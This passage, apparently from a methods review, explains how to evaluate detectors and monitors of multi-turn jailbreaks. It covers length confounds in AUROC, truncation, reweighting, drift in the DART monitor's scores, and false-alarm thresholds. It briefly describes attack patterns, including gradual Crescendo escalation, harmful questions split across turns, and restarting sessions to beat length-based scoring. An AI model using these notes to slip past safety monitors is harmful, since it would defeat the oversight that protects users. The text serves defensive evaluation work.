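The drop from 0.9999 to 0.083 also does not measure how much length contributed, because replacing the negatives changed their source as well as their length and swapped many direct attacks for harmless chats. The two classes also differ in wording. Mishra and colleagues describe the attacks as human-authored, but GPT-4 wrote most of the dialogues, while the ShareGPT conversations come from real users. The rebuild does establish that the near-perfect score on CoSafe was no evidence that the detector could recognise harm.

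### Whether length is a legitimate signal

Length may be a legitimate signal for a detector if harmful sessions really are longer. Someone who extracts a forbidden procedure piece by piece, for example, needs several turns. Zhou and colleagues found that all five models they tested produced harmful dialogues more often when the parts of a harmful question were split across turns than when the same parts arrived together in one message.

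*Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (2024) compared real distributions of length and reports that harmful conversations had a slightly higher median and a longer tail than harmless ones, though the two groups overlapped substantially. The paper suggests using length and complexity to flag conversations broadly, then checking the flagged ones.

Research on hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, offers a stronger precedent. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones, and that simple length statistics often detect them as well as more sophisticated methods.

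Mishra and colleagues also looked for gradual attacks in 200,000 real English conversations from WildChat, but found only 59 that escalated according to moderation labels. When these were compared with 59 benign conversations, the number of turns had an AUROC of 0.68, while their weighted sum had 0.59. With so few sessions, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.78 for turn count. Mishra and colleagues consider the sample too small to support any claim about transfer.

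Part of the 0.68 may come from the definition of a positive session. A conversation can't escalate in one turn, and a longer conversation has more messages that a moderation system might flag. Even so, length and harm are quite likely related in real traffic, and an evaluator shouldn't assume they aren't.

A detector that counts turns gets its AUROC over finished sessions from their final lengths, which are not available while the sessions are running. At turn 2, every session has had two turns, so the detector gives them all the same score. In the running example, a rule that raises an alarm at turn 4 would flag P2 and P3, but it would also flag N2 and N3 at the same turn, and it would miss P1, which ends after three turns.

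The number of turns so far still gives a live detector some information. Suppose 60% of harmful sessions and 30% of benign ones reach turn 5. Reaching turn 5 then doubles the odds that a session is harmful, for example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. But the odds double for every session that reaches turn 5, so this information cannot help the detector distinguish between them. It can only justify treating long sessions in general as more suspicious, which would mostly affect students, programmers and others with long harmless tasks.

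The relation between session length and harm is also unlikely to stay the same across settings. Attacks in CoSafe are longer than the sessions they are compared with, while successful Crescendo attacks can be shorter than failed ones. Attacks are shorter when the target model complies sooner, and may be longer when it keeps refusing for more turns. An attacker who learns that the detector gives higher scores to long sessions can start a new one.

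Althoubi found that how well answer length predicted correctness also depended on the setting. Length had an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark, but its performance varied between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Another confidence signal, the probability that the model assigned to its answer, predicted correct answers in one model when step-by-step reasoning was off and wrong answers when it was on, although the model's parameters were the same.

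The objection is strongest for someone reviewing finished logs, because the final length is known. If harmful sessions are longer in the operator's own traffic, it makes sense to sort the review queue partly by length. But the operator can count turns without buying or training a detector, so a detector should be judged by how much it improves on that count. The link between length and harm also has to be present in the operator's traffic. In CoSafe, the link comes from the dataset's design, which compares attacks written in three turns with single messages.

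## Testing for the length effect and removing it

To check for a length effect, an evaluator needs each session's label, its length in turns and in tokens, and the detector's score for it. The first two checks use only the labels and lengths, so the evaluator can run them before training a detector.

### Plotting lengths and scoring the length-only baseline

The evaluator first plots the session lengths of each class, in both turns and tokens, because averages alone can mislead. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), a study of AI agents that fix software bugs, found that failed runs on one benchmark took around 20 more steps than successful ones for two agents, OpenHands and SWE-agent, and 49 more for a third, Prometheus. But the failures seemed to split into those that ended fairly quickly and those that continued for a long and unpredictable number of steps. SWE-agent's runs were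 also usually two to three times as long as those of OpenHands, so a plot that pooled the agents would partly show which agent had produced each run. It is safer to plot each agent, attack method and source corpus separately.

A spike at one length usually means a program stopped the sessions there. If a range of lengths contains only one class, no analysis can separate length from harm within that range.

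The second check is the length-only baseline, which uses the number of turns as the detector's score. The evaluator computes the session AUROC of this score, then repeats the test with the number of tokens. An AUROC near 0 is as much of a warning as one near 1, because it means the harmful sessions are the shorter ones.

An AUROC of 0.5 for turn count doesn't rule out a length effect. Suppose half of the harmful sessions have 3 turns, the other half have 20, and every benign session has 10. The AUROC is exactly 0.5, but a detector could separate the classes perfectly by flagging very short and very long sessions. To catch this, the evaluator can train a small classifier, such as a decision tree, on length alone and compute its AUROC on the test sessions.

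Sessions with equal turn counts can also differ in token count. A refusal is usually shorter than a full answer, so sessions with many refusals tend to have fewer tokens. Every session in CRA-Bench has eight user turns, and Mishra and colleagues report an AUROC of about 0.50 for turn count. But their detector, CRA-Net, also receives the token length of each reply, and a turn-count baseline can't test for differences in reply length. Counting the user's and the model's tokens separately would test for those differences.

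A similar baseline exists for timing. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines methods that read an agent's run turn by turn and try to raise an alarm at the turn where the run went wrong. A rule that ignored the text and always raised the alarm at the fourth turn was right in about a quarter of 163 failed test runs. A classifier based on the words of the current turn was right in only twice as many.

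### Comparing sessions of similar length

The third check divides the sessions into length bands and computes an AUROC within each band. If band b contains n⁺ harmful and n⁻ benign sessions, it has n⁺ × n⁻ positive-negative pairs. The *length-adjusted AUROC* is the average of the band AUROCs, weighted by these numbers of pairs:

length-adjusted AUROC = Σ (n⁺ × n⁻ × AUROC in band b) / Σ (n⁺ × n⁻).

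A length-adjusted AUROC estimates how often the detector scores a harmful session higher than a benign one of similar length. Medical statisticians call this covariate adjustment, and *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data* applies it to studies that follow patients until an event occurs.

Suppose a test set has 100 harmful and 100 benign sessions, and all the sessions within a band are equally long.

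| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 90 |
| Benign | 90 | 10 |

Of the 10,000 pairs of one harmful and one benign session, turn count ranks the harmful session higher in the 8,100 where the harmful session is long and the benign one is short, and lower in the 100 where the harmful session is short and the benign one is long. The other 1,800 pairs are ties, which count half, so the AUROC of length alone is (8,100 + 900) / 10,000 = 0.90. Within each length band all the pairs tie, so both band AUROCs and the length-adjusted AUROC are 0.5.

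Another detector might have an AUROC of 0.90 both overall and within each length band. The adjusted AUROC, unlike the overall one, can show that it does more than count turns.

The adjustment makes the AUROC estimate less precise, because only 1,800 of the 10,000 pairs count and each band has only ten sessions of its rarer class. If the lengths of the two classes don't overlap, as in CoSafe, no pairs are left and the adjusted AUROC is undefined. The evaluator should also report the AUROC of each band, because values of 0.9 and 0.1 in two equally weighted bands would average to an uninformative 0.5.

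Bands that are too wide leave some of the length effect in place. Suppose the six example sessions are split into one band of sessions with up to four turns and another of longer sessions. Under the maximum rule, the detector's adjusted AUROC is 3/4, compared with 8/9 overall. But turn count alone also reaches 3/4 within these bands, up from 4/9 overall, because both short harmful sessions are longer than N1. The evaluator should therefore score the length-only baseline within the bands too, and narrow them until the baseline's AUROC is close to 0.5. That would be impossible with these six sessions, since no two have the same length.

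### What content adds to length

The evaluator fits two simple models on development sessions, one using only session length and the other using length and the detector's score. The second model's AUROC on the test sessions minus the first's shows how much the detector improves on a turn count.

The AUROC of the second model means little by itself. *The effect of host factors on discriminatory performance of a transcriptomic signature*, a study of a blood test for tuberculosis risk, explains that a combined score may perform well even when the test is poor, if the added variable is a good classifier.

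In the example with 200 sessions, suppose the combined score ranks every long session above every short one and uses content only to order sessions within a band. If it ranks 75% of the pairs within bands correctly, its overall AUROC is (8,100 + 1,350) / 10,000 = 0.945. Perfect ranking within bands would raise it only to 0.99. A fairly useful detector can therefore beat the baseline by only 0.045, and an AUROC of 0.945 can look excellent when most of it comes from length.

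An evaluator can also test for a length effect directly by adding harmless text to a session and checking whether the detector's score changes. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, an October 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, includes such a test of DART, a monitor that tracks changes in an agent's internal state.

| Text added to the context | Average score | Flagged |
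|---|---|---|
| None | −14.5 | 0% |
| Long harmless narrative | −7.3 | 0% |
| Harmless instruction, worded like an attack | +8.6 | 98% |
| Malicious instruction | +21.5 | 100% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the monitor is not a length detector, which is right at their threshold because the monitor never flagged the long narrative. But the narrative raised the average score by 7.2 points, a fifth of the rise that a malicious instruction caused. AUROC has no threshold, so a shift of that size could change the ranking of sessions with weaker signs of harm. The third row suggests that the monitor mostly responds to inserted instructions, whether harmful or not, which is a larger problem.

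### Matching and equal-length generation

If the checks find a length effect, the evaluator can try to remove it from the test set, the training set or the detector. Correcting the test set reveals the problem but doesn't fix it, because a detector trained on confounded data may still rely on length when it is tested on balanced data.

Matching selects sessions so that both classes have the same distribution of lengths. In the 200-session example, the evaluator could keep all 10 short harmful and all 10 long benign sessions, and draw 10 sessions from each of the larger groups. Length alone would then have an AUROC of 0.5, but the evaluator would have discarded 160 of the 200 sessions.

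Sheta and colleagues started from a very large corpus, so they still had 2,000 WildChat sessions after matching. They dropped all one-turn conversations, then sampled 740 with two or three user turns, 680 of medium length and 580 long ones to match the distribution of attack lengths. The false-positive rate on this sample applies to conversations of those lengths and may differ from the rate in ordinary traffic, which includes one-turn conversations.

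Matching can't work when the lengths of the two classes don't overlap. The evaluator then has to add new sessions, often from another source, in which case the classes also differ by source. Mishra and colleagues compared CoSafe attacks with ShareGPT conversations, all three turns long. CRA-Net had an AUROC of 0.992, and a version without protection against length effects had 1.000. These scores could reflect any difference between the two corpora other than turn count.

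Generating both classes at equal length avoids having to discard sessions. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write a benign counterpart to each attack, and they argue that only the gradual erosion of safety then distinguishes the classes. This claim is too strong because the turn counts are similar but not always equal, the token counts may differ more, and a different system of language models wrote the attacks.

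In *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) edited existing attacks to train RECAST, a system that predicts harm before it occurs. They lengthened short attacks with background and intermediate steps, and expanded the benign sessions to comparable lengths. To make harder benign sessions, one language model found the turns in an attack that supported the harmful outcome, another rewrote them for a safe purpose, and an evaluator checked that the result was harmless. The final set had 5,000 harmful and 5,000 benign sessions.

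The harmful and benign versions share much of their text, so they differ less by source than sessions from two separate corpora would. But the rewriting model's style appears only in the benign versions, and a detector might learn to recognise it. Lengthening also affects timing, because each background turn added before the harm gives a detector another chance to warn early. RECAST warned of 88.3% of failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with false alarms in 12.3% of benign sessions, but its lead might be shorter on the original attacks.

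### Truncation and the PsychoPass experiments

Truncation cuts all sessions at the same turn. Ozmen and Majumdar used it in PsychoPass, the most detailed study of a length effect in this field, and their results show that truncation can change which sessions are in the sample as well as how long they are.

The study used 7,525 attacks on four models, generated with Crescendo, which builds up gradually to a harmful request. One language model played the attacker and another judged each reply. An attack ended when it succeeded or after eight turns, and 69.6% succeeded. The positives are the successful attacks and the negatives are the failed ones, with no sessions from benign users, so the classifier's task was to predict which attacks would succeed.

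Ozmen and Majumdar turned each message into a point, using either its word frequencies or a neural text encoder, and measured the path the conversation took through these points. Their features included the path's length, the distance between its ends, how direct it was, and the timing of unusual values. They trained logistic regression and gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees) on 80% of the attacks and tested on the rest.

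The AUROC on whole sessions was 0.991 with or without turn count as a feature, because path length could substitute for it. Failed attacks always used all eight turns and successful ones averaged 3.3, so either feature was almost enough to predict the outcome.

For the second experiment, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only the first six turns of each attack and dropped every attack that had ended sooner. This left 2,926 attacks, of which 21.9% had succeeded. The AUROC, averaged over ten random seeds, was between 0.653 and 0.700 depending on the encoder and classifier. About 30% of the attacks that the classifiers flagged had succeeded, only modestly more than the 21.9% in the sample.

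The published percentages imply roughly these numbers of attacks:

| Outcome | All attacks | Lasting at least six turns | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 5,240 | 641 | 12% |
| Failure | 2,290 | 2,285 | nearly 100% |

Truncation removed 88% of the successes, all of them quick ones, and almost no failures. The AUROC of 0.65 to 0.70 therefore measures performance on a narrower task, predicting whether an attack that has lasted six turns will succeed by the eighth. The quick successes may have been easier or harder to recognise from their content. The fall from 0.991 combines the loss of length information with this change of sample, so it does not measure the length effect alone.

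The remaining sessions also aren't fully comparable. An attack that succeeded at its sixth turn stays in the sample in full, including the harmful reply. Token counts can still differ. With the neural encoder, path length remained one of the most reliable features even though every path had the same number of messages.

In the third experiment, Ozmen and Majumdar cut the same 2,926 attacks shorter still and compared their classifiers with Llama Guard 4. These are the AUROCs, using word frequencies for the two path classifiers:

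| Turns kept | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.697 | 0.682 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 0.668 | 0.659 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.622 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 0.651 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.609 | 0.586 | 0.488 |

Ozmen and Majumdar conclude that the path gives a usable warning within the first few turns. But their two-turn result covers only attacks that lasted at least six turns, and a live monitor has no way to identify those attacks at turn 2. A better test would use the first two turns of every attack still running after turn 2 to predict its outcome.

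The comparison with Llama Guard also favours the path classifiers. They were trained on attacks of the same kind to predict success, whereas Llama Guard classifies content as safe or unsafe. Both classes consist of attacks, so even a good content filter could have an AUROC near 0.5.

Truncation can also remove the harm from sessions where it begins late. In the set of six sessions, cutting at turn 2 removes every turn from the onset of harm onwards in P2 and P3. Both would still be labelled "harmful", but they would contain nothing harmful for a detector to find.

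### How much of the separation comes from length

Ozmen and Majumdar also try to calculate how much of the separation is due to length. They divide the features into a length part, whose average changes with the number of turns, and a shape part, whose average does not. They assume that the two parts are independent and normally distributed within each class, and that each part has the same spread in successes and failures.

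Let d_L and d_S be the distances between the class averages of the length and shape parts, measured in standard deviations. Under these assumptions, the best possible AUROC is

AUROC = Φ(√((d_L² + d_S²) / 2)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to a total distance of 3.35. With equal lengths d_L is zero, so the AUROC of 0.700 gives d_S = 0.74. It follows that d_L = √(3.35² − 0.74²) ≈ 3.27, and that length accounts for about 95% of the squared distance.

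Ozmen and Majumdar present the formula as predicting the drop in AUROC between their first two experiments, but the calculation takes both AUROCs as inputs, so the 95% only restates them on another scale. The assumptions also fit the data badly. Failed attacks all have eight turns, while successful attacks vary in length. The two AUROCs also come from different samples, because truncation removed some successful attacks.

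A second formula gives an upper limit of exp(−d²/8) on the error rate of a single-feature classifier, where d is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations. Ozmen and Majumdar use it to explain why short prefixes suffice. For an AUROC of 0.61, d is about 0.4 and the upper limit is 98%. Guessing would have a lower error rate, so the formula explains very little here.

### Reweighting and adversarial training

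Reweighting keeps every session but changes how much it counts. In the 200-session example, the evaluator could give the short sessions half the total weight in each class. Each short harmful session would then count 5 times and each long one 0.56 times, while each short benign session would count 0.56 times and each long one 5 times. With these weights, length alone would have an AUROC of 0.5.

Ten sessions would then carry half of the harmful class's weight, and the 100 harmful sessions would have an effective sample size of about 36. Reweighting also keeps the pairs of unequal length, in which length now acts as noise. The combined score that ranked 75% of pairs correctly within bands would have a reweighted AUROC of only 0.625, because half of the pairs would be of unequal length and it would always rank the longer session higher in those, which is correct only half the time.

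Mishra and colleagues use a related method to train CRA-Net. They draw each small batch of training sessions so that harmful and benign sessions have matching lengths, and length therefore doesn't help the model tell them apart during training. Like matching, this method works only where harmful and benign sessions overlap in length.

They combine it with adversarial training. A second small network predicts the number of turns from CRA-Net's internal state. Training adjusts CRA-Net to predict harm more accurately and to make the second network's predictions less accurate. If this succeeds, the internal state contains little information about length. The table repeats CRA-Net's AUROCs with and without this length penalty and adds its false-positive rates at thresholds chosen to catch 90% of harmful validation sessions.

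| CRA-Bench version | AUROC with penalty | AUROC without | False-positive rate with penalty | False-positive rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.8% | 45.0% |
| Paraphrased | 0.829 | 0.931 | 42.5% | 24.2% |

The penalty helped on the original version but hurt on the paraphrased one. Every session has eight user turns, so neither change can come from removing a difference in turn count between the classes. The penalty may have constrained the network generally, or reduced how much it tracks its position in the session. Chance may also contribute, because two training runs of the same network can give different results. Mishra and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling test sessions, so the intervals don't include this variation. Training on each version several times with different random seeds would show how much of the difference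 is real.

Their larger benchmark with five families gives little support for the penalty either. CRA-Net did better without it on three families, equally well on one and slightly worse on one. On CoSafe, where turn count does separate the classes, AUROC was 1.000 with and without the penalty.

Adversarial training can also fail without any sign in the AUROC. It hides length from the adversary network, but a stronger classifier might still recover it. The evaluator can check by training a new classifier to predict length from the finished detector's internal state. If harmful sessions are longer in the operator's traffic, a successful penalty may also remove useful information.

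### Scores that drift with position

Detectors that add up turn scores need another kind of correction, because the scores of harmless turns add up too. CUSUM subtracts the typical score of a harmless turn from each turn's score, whereas Wang and colleagues corrected how DART calculates its scores.

Whenever the agent receives a user message or a tool's output, DART reads the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the context so far. It measures how far the state has moved along the direction from the average change in benign runs to the average change in harmful ones. DART adds up these movements and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

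Scoring changes in the hidden state, rather than the state itself, helps with single segments of text because it cancels the state's growth with context length. On a benchmark of injected instructions, the average AUROC was 0.925 for changes and 0.884 for states. But the changes sum to the current state minus the first one, so adding them up brings back the effect of length.

If harmless segments have an average score of c, t of them add about c × t to a run's total score. Wang and colleagues measured this on ASEval, a benchmark that inserts harmful instructions into otherwise benign agent runs. In one diagnostic test, c was about −6 for Qwen3-8B and −28 for Qwen3-32B. The total therefore fell as the run went on, and in all 40 harmful runs of each model it was highest at the opening segment, before any attack. The AUROC over runs was 0.41 for Qwen3-8B and 0.48 for Qwen3-32B, compared with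 about 0.8 over single segments.

To correct this, Wang and colleagues removed the direction's component along the average benign change, then its components along the directions in which benign changes varied most. In the main test on ASEval, this raised the AUROC from 0.57–0.71 to 0.90–0.98 across six models. For Qwen3-8B, removing the average alone raised it only from 0.712 to 0.750, and removing one more direction raised it to 0.912. Position in the run explained 57% of the variation along the average benign change for Qwen3-8B and 65% for Qwen3-32B. The segment's token length explained almost none.

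Some drift remains after the correction, usually upwards, and it raises the class with longer runs more. Wang and colleagues argue that the drift is harmless because it raises both classes alike, but this holds only if harmful and benign runs have the same number of segments.

Length could also affect results on ActorBreaker, a set of topic-matched pairs built by Wang and colleagues. The harmful half consists of 600 published attacks, averaging 5.0 user turns, that hide a harmful goal behind questions about a related person, organisation or event. The benign half comes from a companion dataset of 1,680 conversations. Wang and colleagues matched the two through shared identifiers, so both conversations in a pair concern the same subject but differ in intent, and they used only the user's messages. Pairing by subject makes it harder for a monitor to rely on topic, but it doesn't control for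 length.

The monitor in this test used DART's uncorrected direction. It flagged at least 92% of the successful attacks on five of the six models and 14% on the sixth, with false alarms in 11% of benign conversations on average. For the two models with measured drift, each benign turn added an average of 2.6 to the total on one and 5.0 on the other, so a longer harmless conversation would tend to score higher. Scoring the 600 pairs by turn count alone would show whether length helped or hurt the monitor.

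## Setting a threshold and counting false alarms per session

A detector needs a threshold before it can raise an alarm, even if none of its AUROC is due to session length. AUROC gives little help in choosing that threshold because it averages the detection rate over every false-positive rate, while the operator will use only one. For example, a detector can have an AUROC of 0.95 and still catch no attacks at any false-positive rate below 5%, if its detection rate is 0 up to that point and 1 above it.

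Real detectors can have a high AUROC and still catch few attacks at a low false-positive rate. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal signals, using single prompts from twelve families of attack. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representations with those of known harmful and benign prompts. On Llama-2, it had an AUROC of 0.942 for a family of attacks that end in an optimised suffix. It caught 11.4% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. On Llama-3, the AUROC for the same family was 0.918, but a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives caught only 0.2% of the attacks.

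The *session false-positive rate* is the share of benign sessions with at least one alarm, at any turn. To keep this rate within a limit, the evaluator scores a set of benign sessions and chooses a threshold that only the permitted share of them reach. With 1,000 benign sessions and a limit of 1%, the threshold lies between the tenth and eleventh highest session scores. If the detector runs live, each session's score is its highest running value.

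### How false alarms add up

If every turn of a benign session has a probability p of raising a false alarm, and the turns are independent, a session of n turns has at least one false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1% per turn, 18% of 20-turn sessions and 39% of 50-turn sessions would have at least one false alarm. Keeping the session rate at 1% over 20 turns would require a rate of about 0.05% per turn, or one false alarm in 2,000 turns.

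False alarms within a session are usually correlated, so fewer sessions have at least one than if turns were independent. A malware analyst's questions may set off a detector repeatedly, while a conversation about recipes never does. Suppose one benign session in ten has a false-alarm rate of 10% per turn and the others have none. The average is 1% per turn, but at most 10% of benign sessions can have a false alarm, however long they run.

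| Turns | Independent turns | One session in ten prone to alarms | All turns in a session alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| 20 | 18% | 9% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 10% | 1% |

All three cases average 0.2 alarms per 20-turn session. Correlation only concentrates the alarms in fewer sessions. In the middle case, the overall rate is 9%, but the detector would interrupt 88% of the analysts' 20-turn sessions.

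The same arithmetic applies when several detectors check one action. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, seven detectors each set to a 10% false-positive rate produced a combined review rate of 47%. Independent detectors would have produced 52%, so correlation lowered the rate by only five percentage points. The benchmark therefore applies the false-positive budget to the combined score. An evaluator can likewise apply it to each session's highest score, which avoids having to estimate the correlation between turns.

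CRA-Net, the network that Mishra and colleagues trained on scripted sessions, shows how much session length can affect the share of real chats flagged. With thresholds from the paraphrased benchmark, it flagged 1.8% of 222 ShareGPT chats with three user turns, but at least 20% of 1,000 ShareGPT chats with 2 to 16 turns. Having more turns that could be flagged can't alone explain the difference. If each turn had the same independent chance of being flagged, the rate would rise from 1.8% to only about 9% even if every chat had 16 turns. CRA-Net's scores may also rise later in a chat, or longer chats may contain more text that resembles an attack.

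A threshold chosen for complete prompts can produce many more false alarms when the detector applies it after every turn. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) tested this on requests disguised with word-substitution ciphers, each available both as one prompt and as a series of user turns. Their detector, JDPI, compares a text with typical harmful and benign examples. Its false-positive rate was 11% on complete prompts. The rate was 51% when it scored each turn alone and any turn could raise the alarm, and 22% when it scored all the user's messages so far.

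An ordinary classifier using the same text representations had an AUROC of 0.958 and a false-positive rate of 11% on complete prompts, but it flagged all 328 benign conversations. If each turn independently had an 11% chance of being flagged, about one of the 328 conversations would still go unflagged even if each had 50 turns. The more probable cause is that unfinished conversations generally score higher than complete prompts. An earlier training stage of JDPI also flagged every benign conversation, although its AUROC on complete prompts was 0.959, almost the same as the final version's 0.964.

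### Thresholds that change during a session

A fixed threshold gives long benign sessions more false alarms than short ones. The operator can even this out by raising the threshold as a session continues. The threshold can depend only on the number of turns so far, because the final length is unknown.

One method divides the false-alarm budget among the turns. If the probability of a false alarm at turn t is at most αₜ, and the αₜ sum to at most 1%, the session false-positive rate cannot exceed 1%, whatever the session's length or the correlation between turns. Setting αₜ to 0.6% divided by t² meets this condition and allows a false-alarm rate of 0.6% at turn 1, 0.006% at turn 10 and 0.0015% at turn 20.

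Under this guarantee, the false-alarm rate at turn 20 is about one in 67,000 sessions, and few evaluators have enough long benign sessions to set such a threshold accurately. The detector also becomes least sensitive late in the session, when gradual harm is most likely to appear. An attacker could discuss harmless topics until the threshold was too high to catch a harmful request.

A fixed threshold is usually the better choice, as long as the evaluator sets it on sessions with realistic lengths and reports the false-positive rate for each length band. A rising threshold makes more sense when benign scores drift upwards with position, because it can cancel the drift. For an agent that runs for days, a per-session false-positive rate is not very useful, since almost any detector will eventually raise a false alarm. False alarms per 1,000 turns or per day would be a more useful measure.

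### How many alarms are correct

Harmful sessions are rare in most traffic, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the share of alarms that are correct, called precision, from the true-positive rate (TPR), the false-positive rate (FPR) and the share of cases that are positive, π:

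precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Suppose 1 session in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful sessions with a session false-positive rate of 1%. In a million sessions, it catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 benign ones. Of the 10,890 alarms, 900 are correct, or about 8%.

Catching every harmful session would raise precision only to 9%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 15%. If the 1% false-positive rate applied to each turn instead of each session, and sessions had 20 turns with independent false alarms, precision would fall to about 0.5%.

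Precision measured on a benchmark can therefore be misleading. Corll's phrase-matching filter, for example, had a precision of 81.5%, which Corll takes as evidence that the phrase lists are specific enough for production. That figure comes from a test set in which 5.5% of conversations were attacks. If attacks made up 1 conversation in 1,000, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 7%.

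Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. A reviewer would read about twelve flagged sessions to find a harmful one, which may be reasonable for serious harms. If each alarm ended the session automatically, the operator would cut off about eleven harmless users for every harmful one.

### Average precision and detection at low false-positive rates

*Average precision* measures how many false alarms a reviewer would meet while working down a list of sessions ranked by score. The evaluator calculates the precision at each harmful session and averages the results. In the six-session example, the harmful sessions rank first, second and fourth, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 3, or 0.92. With 100 copies of each benign session, 100 copies of N2 would come before P3. The precision at P3 would then be 3/103, and the average precision would fall to 0.68, while the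 AUROC would still be 8/9.

AUROC has the same probabilistic meaning at any prevalence. For that reason, *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) rejects the common argument that average precision, or the area under the precision-recall curve that it approximates, is preferable because AUROC is too optimistic when positives are rare. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) agrees, and warns against confusing how rare a condition is with how serious errors are. In the six-session example, an AUROC of 8/9 correctly describes the ranking with or without the extra copies, but a reviewer can't tell from it how many harmless sessions come before P3.

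Average precision is most useful when the test set has the same share of harmful sessions as the operator's traffic. On a benchmark where half the sessions are harmful, it is a poor indicator of a reviewer's workload. Comparing detectors by average precision is also unfair when their test sets have different shares of harmful sessions.

Detection at a fixed low false-positive rate avoids this dependence on prevalence and corresponds to a choice the operator has to make. It can also reverse a ranking based on AUROC. The table gives averages over the twelve attack families for three of the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested with Llama-3. The linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, and the perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability.

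| Detector | AUROC | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| Perplexity filter | 0.595 | 16.0% | 23.3% |

At a false-alarm budget of 1%, the linear probe caught more than twice as many attacks as MTK despite its lower AUROC. The perplexity filter nearly equalled MTK because it caught every attack in the family with optimised suffixes, although it ranked most of the others poorly. At 5%, MTK was the best of the three. Across all four language models in the study, no detector based on internal signals averaged more than 41.6% detection at 1%.

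Evaluators should fix the false-positive rates before seeing the results. *Cogniscope* (Farooque, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this at 1%, 5% and 10% in a synthetic benchmark for early signs of cognitive decline. Confirming a very low rate requires many benign sessions. If a detector raises no alarms in N independent benign sessions, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/N. Zero alarms in 1,000 sessions is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million benign sessions.

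### Benchmark targets and false-alarm budgets

An evaluator can choose the threshold that catches 90% of the attacks in a benchmark, or the one that keeps false alarms on real chats below a set limit. Mishra and colleagues tried both thresholds with CRA-Net and CRA-Net DA, the version trained to ignore which family an attack belongs to. They used attacks from their five-family benchmark and 1,000 real conversations from ShareGPT.

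| | CRA-Net | CRA-Net DA |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for 90% detection on the benchmark | 0.509 | 0.476 |
| ShareGPT chats flagged at that threshold | 80% | 100% |
| Threshold for a 1% budget on ShareGPT | 0.774 | 0.492 |
| Benchmark attacks detected at that threshold | 64% | 100% |

The benchmark thresholds would be unusable in practice. Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend setting a false-alarm budget on real chats, and they consider CRA-Net DA's 100% detection their best operating point. Using real chats to set the budget is better because operators have plenty of ordinary traffic to measure but very few labelled attacks.

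The result for CRA-Net DA is fragile, however. Raising its threshold by 0.016 reduced the share of flagged chats from 100% to zero, so all 1,000 chats must have scored within that range. A slight shift in the scores of ordinary chats could bring the false alarms back. Mishra and colleagues also chose the thresholds and reported the false-positive rates on the same chats, after removing those with unsafe keywords. A separate, unfiltered sample would be a fairer test. The 64% and 100% detection rates apply only to scripted attacks.

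A threshold can produce more false alarms than intended if the calibration data differ from real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users, MTK's false-positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. Equally small calibration samples from ToxicChat gave lower false-positive rates, so sample size wasn't the cause. With Llama-2, recalibrating MTK on ToxicChat lowered its false-positive rate from 23.6% to 5.4%, but average detection also fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, which shows that the high detection under the Dolly threshold had depended on the excess false alarms.

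*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of text-similarity guardrails for AI agents, reports a similar failure. Its calibrated thresholds raised no alerts on 192 benign replies from either of two models, but on new request templates and source formats they flagged 7.8% of one model's benign replies and 35.9% of the other's. For the first model, the higher threshold also reduced correct detections from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19. Sheta and colleagues found that GradSafe's threshold also failed to transfer from synthetic chats to real ones.

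Unlabelled attacks among the real chats can also push the threshold too high. If attacks made up 2% of the calibration chats and all scored above the benign ones, a threshold that flagged only 1% of the chats would miss half of the attacks. The evaluator should read the highest-scoring chats and remove any attacks before setting the threshold.

### Checking an AUROC against a false-positive rate

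Raising a detector's threshold can't make it catch more of the same sessions, so a reader can sometimes spot a problem from published figures alone. In the results of Mishra and colleagues, for example, CRA-Net DA's detection rate on the benchmark appears to rise from 90% to 100% when its threshold rises from 0.476 to 0.492. The 90% is probably the target used to choose the threshold, not the detection rate measured on the test set.

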